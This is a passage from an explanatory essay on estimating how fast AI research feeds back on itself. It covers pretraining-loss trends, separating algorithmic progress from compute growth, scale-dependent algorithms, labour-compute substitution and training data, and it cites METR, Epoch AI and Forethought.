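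The weights have to change along with the shares. Using the starting shares for the whole six months would give a ratio of 0.99, and using the final shares would give 0.54. Even 0.84 probably understates the growth of effort, because the AI systems also improved during that time.

The evidence on output has changed just as abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the pretraining loss figures that OpenAI had published for its models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after its main training stage. They found that it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

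This does not mean that algorithmic efficiency is growing seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company uses more training compute, so loss reflects effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. How fast effective compute is now growing also depends on how fast it was growing before. Suppose loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute had been growing by 50% a year, it would now be growing about 18-fold a year. If it had been growing tenfold a year, it would now be growing more than ten million-fold a year, which is not credible.

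A sevenfold rise in efficiency growth would also be very hard to explain with the Jones equation. If θ is constant, effort would have to rise at the same time by at least sevenfold with λ = 1, or about 50-fold with λ = 0.5. The figures for staff and chips show no sign of a jump that large, so AI systems would have had to supply nearly all of it.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and one of its leaders described the model that appeared around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the accumulated research all at once, and then used computing power it had not previously been able to exploit. The inputs behind the sudden fall in loss would then belong mostly to 2024 and 2025.

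If so, an estimate of r should average over the whole period. Under the fitted trends, loss fell by roughly 0.07 from late 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.12 in the following nine months. The average is close to 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate, whereas the rate in the last nine months alone is about seven times the earlier rate. The delay explains why progress looks so abrupt, but AI may also have contributed, since OpenAI's use of coding inference surged in the same months. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

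Loss can also miss progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap is equivalent to about a 30-fold increase in effective compute, using Cunningham and colleagues' factor of 6.5. An output series based on loss would record almost none of that increase.

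Steady growth was already doubtful before 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of the four measures it examined. The fourth was based on a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The rate of progress and r therefore both depend on which abilities the output series covers.

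Such irregular growth could help separate λ from β, but only with dated measurements of efficiency, staff, experimental compute and AI inference from the same company. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and asks them to publish the data.

Even outsiders who have seen such data have so far been able to publish little of it. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI had caused 80% of the past year's acceleration, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for growth in research compute. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could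 help other companies develop AI faster.

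## Separating AI research from growth in compute

Estimates of r for AI depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, which nobody can observe directly. Forecasters usually calculate it as a residual. They measure how much AI capabilities have improved, subtract the part that larger training runs explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms, much as economists calculate TFP by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. If growth in compute produced part of this residual, the estimate of r will be too high. This error matters most for forecasts of a software feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips.

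### How the residual becomes a series for A

Cunningham and colleagues describe the conventional model in an appendix:

capability = A · T

T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Capability is in units of effective compute, the amount of training compute that some fixed older method would need to do equally well. Researchers get this amount from a scaling law, an equation fitted to the performance of models of different sizes. Dividing both sides by T gives A, and in growth rates

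growth of A = growth of capability − growth of T

Suppose one year's best model trains on 10 units of compute and the next year's on 40. According to the scaling law, the first year's method would have needed 120 units to match the second model. Capability has risen 12-fold and compute fourfold, so A has tripled. If research effort also tripled, r is 1.

This calculation measures research only if three things are true. First, the scaling law must hold for the older method, usually at a scale where nobody has tried it. If the older method would have needed only 60 units, A rose by half instead of tripling. Second, a better algorithm must multiply capability by the same factor at every scale, or A will change whenever T does. Third, nothing else, such as better training data, can have contributed to the improvement.

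*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) was an early attempt to divide progress in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms. It found algorithms about as important as compute. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. However, the companies with the most compute also tend to have the best algorithms, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in historical data. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimate by a factor of ten.

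### Retraining the old methods

Experiments avoid that problem, because researchers can train an old method and a new one on the same amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

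| Modern component | Older alternative | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the model's weights | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09-fold |
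| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

The gains do not multiply. If they did, undoing four kinds of improvement at once (all but the AdamW change) would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. An old component may work badly in a modern model even though it worked well in the model it came from. The modern transformer was also only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017.

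To see whether the gains grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. They fitted each type's results to the equation

loss − 1.9 = k · T^(−a)

where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older version and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39. Its disadvantage grows as T^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. The gap between the two transformers hardly changes.

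The other improvement that depended strongly on scale was a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan scaling, published in 2020, favoured larger models, while the Chinchilla rule of 2022 expands model and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform similarly at moderate scales and diverge at larger ones, although the gain from switching to Chinchilla stays below tenfold for most training runs of recent years.

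The revised version of the paper extrapolates to the compute of 2023 and estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Scale-dependent changes make up almost 90% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The first version estimated 6,930-fold. Both estimates are below 22,000-fold, and better data or untested innovations could explain the difference.

The extrapolation runs from experiments that took eight processors three days to training runs more than a hundred thousand times as large. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so someone might find settings that help large LSTMs. But the direction of the effect does not depend on extrapolation, because the transformer's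 advantage rose from about sixfold to 26-fold within the experiments, in the first version's results.

Cunningham and colleagues put the rates of progress implied by this work at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If research effort triples each year, these give an r of 0.37 and 0.83. (The revised total of 3,360-fold over eleven years is 2.1-fold a year, or an r of 0.67.)

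The choice of older method to compare against matters as much as the scale. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of identical modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow at all when measured against a plain transformer. Someone using the LSTM comparison would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had discovered anything during that time.

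### What happens when compute stops growing

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's figures to estimate how much progress there would have been if training compute had not grown. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency at the frontier rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Assuming research effort tripled each year, r is 1.1 at the frontier and 0.6 at constant compute.

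Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer. The other improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates amount to less than threefold in eight years. About twofold of that comes from mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each word. Forethought cites later work that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold from this design at larger scales, so the gain from it may depend on scale too.

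Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) · T

When T is larger than A, this is the conventional model, and capability rises in proportion to A. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become, because there is too little compute to use them. In the table, research triples A every year, while compute quadruples once and then stops growing.

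| Year | A | T | Capability | Measured efficiency (capability / T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 48 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 144 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 256 | 16 |

If research effort triples each year, a forecaster in year 2 gets an r of 1 and has no sign that growth in efficiency is about to end. By year 4, measured efficiency has stopped rising, so the growth-rate ratio is zero. Automating research in year 2 would have added less than one more doubling of capability, however many automated researchers the company ran.

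The estimate is worse if algorithms are already ahead of compute. Measured efficiency then equals T, so it grows exactly as fast as compute. With compute quadrupling and effort tripling each year, the growth-rate ratio is ln(4)/ln(3), or 1.26. This is above the threshold for acceleration, but it contains no information about research. Progress would end when compute stopped growing.

Real algorithms do not have such a sharp limit. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows smoothly with compute, and part of it is available at any scale. If compute were frozen at today's level, companies would also keep all the benefits that existing methods provide at that level, but they would lose the further gains that those methods, and undiscovered ones, would have brought on larger training runs.

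### Did growing compute decide what researchers looked for?

Cunningham and colleagues also reply to their own example. Companies expected to have far more compute each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best on small training runs. Researchers short of compute could not have tested methods for large runs. The bias towards large scale may therefore reflect what researchers were looking for, which economists call directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for other methods.

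Some evidence suggests that methods suited to small scales exist. Forethought cites a study of data filtering which found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but does harm when compute is plentiful. Gundlach and colleagues also tested components that the field had kept, mostly while models were growing, so their list may omit ideas that help only small models. But the reply does not explain why redirected research would be as productive as the old kind. Academic groups have worked with little compute for years, and nobody has shown that they improved small models as fast as companies improved large ones.

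Forethought also gives a reason why scale dependence could raise forecasts of progress on fixed compute. If larger scales make new kinds of improvement possible, a company that froze its compute at a very high level might find many that nobody could look for before. In that case, an r estimated from smaller training runs could be too low. Scale dependence could therefore make the historical estimate either too high or too low, though the measured slowdown at constant compute is firmer evidence than the possibility of undiscovered methods.

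All these measurements concern pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought considers this dependence likely but found no conclusive evidence for it.

### Compute for testing ideas

The discussion so far has treated compute as an input to the finished model. Researchers also need compute for experiments that show which ideas work, and a shortage of it would slow the discovery of algorithms even if every algorithm worked equally well at all scales. The size of the slowdown depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, for example by designing better experiments, but if σ is below 1, they run out of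 useful work unless compute grows too.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimise their costs, then

log(compute per employee) = constant + σ · log(wage / price of compute)

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. With σ = 2.58, companies would use six times as much compute per employee, and their spending on it would triple relative to wages. With σ = 0, they would use the same amount per employee, and their spending on it would halve relative to wages.

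Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee, so the first specification gives a σ of 2.58. In the second specification, the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model, so the equation also includes training compute. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This specification gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

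| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. That is true of the second column, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate below 1, which changes the result from substitutes to weak complements.

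The data are also weak because headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The most serious gap is in research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The specification meant to measure the effect of the number of frontier experiments therefore assumes that their number is constant.

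Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, yet σ changed completely. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with frontier models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, noting that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

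The history of scaling rules shows the risk of such extrapolation. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the error in Kaplan scaling partly to the small size of the models it was based on. A small test of the transformer would have shown that it was better but greatly understated its advantage. Scale-dependent algorithms therefore make large experiments more valuable, which is a reason to take the second specification seriously despite the weaknesses in its data.

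### When only labour grows

If labour grows while experimental compute stays fixed, the returns to labour alone equal r times labour's weight in research effort. As labour becomes abundant, this weight rises or falls depending on σ.

Suppose that r is 1.5 for expanding both inputs together and labour starts with a weight of one third. The returns to labour alone are then 0.5. A company automates its research and expands its labour, with no new chips:

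| σ | Rise in effort from 10 times the labour | Rise in effort from 1,000 times the labour | Returns to labour at 10 times | Returns to labour at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2-fold | about 170-fold | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.07 | under 0.001 |

With σ = 2.58, progress starts to accelerate once the company has about ten times the labour. With σ = 1, the returns stay at 0.5 and progress fades. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour could not raise research effort by more than half. Whitfill and Wu's general conditions for acceleration on fixed compute follow the same pattern:

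- If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1.
- If σ equals 1, it is r · (labour's weight) > 1.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that progress would accelerate even with a constant human workforce.

The same r of 1.5 can therefore mean acceleration or near-stagnation, depending on a parameter whose two available estimates are 2.58 and about zero.

The fixed-compute case may be less severe than this if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A company that stopped enlarging its models could use each efficiency gain to run more experiments on models of the same capability with the same chips. Effective experimental compute would then grow with A, and the relevant value of r would be closer to the one for both inputs together. The benefit disappears if the company uses the gain to study more capable models instead.

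### Training data

Better data can also raise the residual. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) defines software progress to include both algorithms and data, and calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data explains much of what forecasters credit to algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture and training setup.

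Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quality, and Millidge acknowledges offering little detailed evidence. Experiments by Patel and Han support the claim at small scale. They measured separate gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from models, but multiplying these to get 44-fold overstates the total, because changing both together raised efficiency only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. They think model research contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that would not show up in small experiments.

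Data can also distort the output series, depending on what models learn from it. Millidge argues that developers increasingly choose data that resembles the tests used to judge models. Suppose a company buys thousands of worked mathematics problems, and its model's test score rises as much as it would have with ten times the compute. Measured efficiency has risen tenfold, but the model may be little better at AI research, the ability that the feedback loop requires.

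It is also unclear whether gains from data can continue. Filtering a fixed stock of web pages has a limit, and Cunningham and colleagues regard it as a one-time boost. They think companies could more easily expand the supply of data for later training stages, perhaps by having AI systems build the exercises. Patel and Han mention Ryan Greenblatt's point in favour of automation, which is that researchers can test a new dataset by training on it, and AI systems could do this work in large quantities.

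### Experiments that would separate the causes

Millidge proposes training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute each time. Patel and Han have since done something similar with public methods, using up to 10^19 operations. Repeating the experiment at 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 operations would show whether the savings depend on scale. If new recipes saved the same proportion of compute at all three scales, the conventional residual would be a fair measure of research. If they saved three times as much at each step, part of the measured progress would disappear when compute stopped growing. Companies could run this experiment with their private methods, and they should score the models on research tasks as well as text prediction.

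Retraining would improve the output series but would not help estimate σ. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and experimental compute, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own. Suppose that, compared with an ordinary team, a team with twice the staff makes 1.2 times as much progress, a team with twice the compute makes 1.3 times as much, and a team with twice both makes 1.7 times as much. The last figure implies that λ is about 0.77, since 2^0.77 is about 1.7. If σ were 1, the two separate gains would multiply to 1.7, but 1.2 × 1.3 is only 1.56. The shortfall means that doubling one input helps more when the other is doubled too, so σ is below 1.

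This would take up a great deal of a company's staff time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers to estimate the same three figures, which takes little time but relies on guesses about situations they have not experienced. Another option is to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. METR has tried spending more on AI agents that speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than human progress did. Researchers experimenting with today's agents might therefore mistake the agents' limits for a shortage of compute. Including some teams with extra human researchers would help to tell the two apart.
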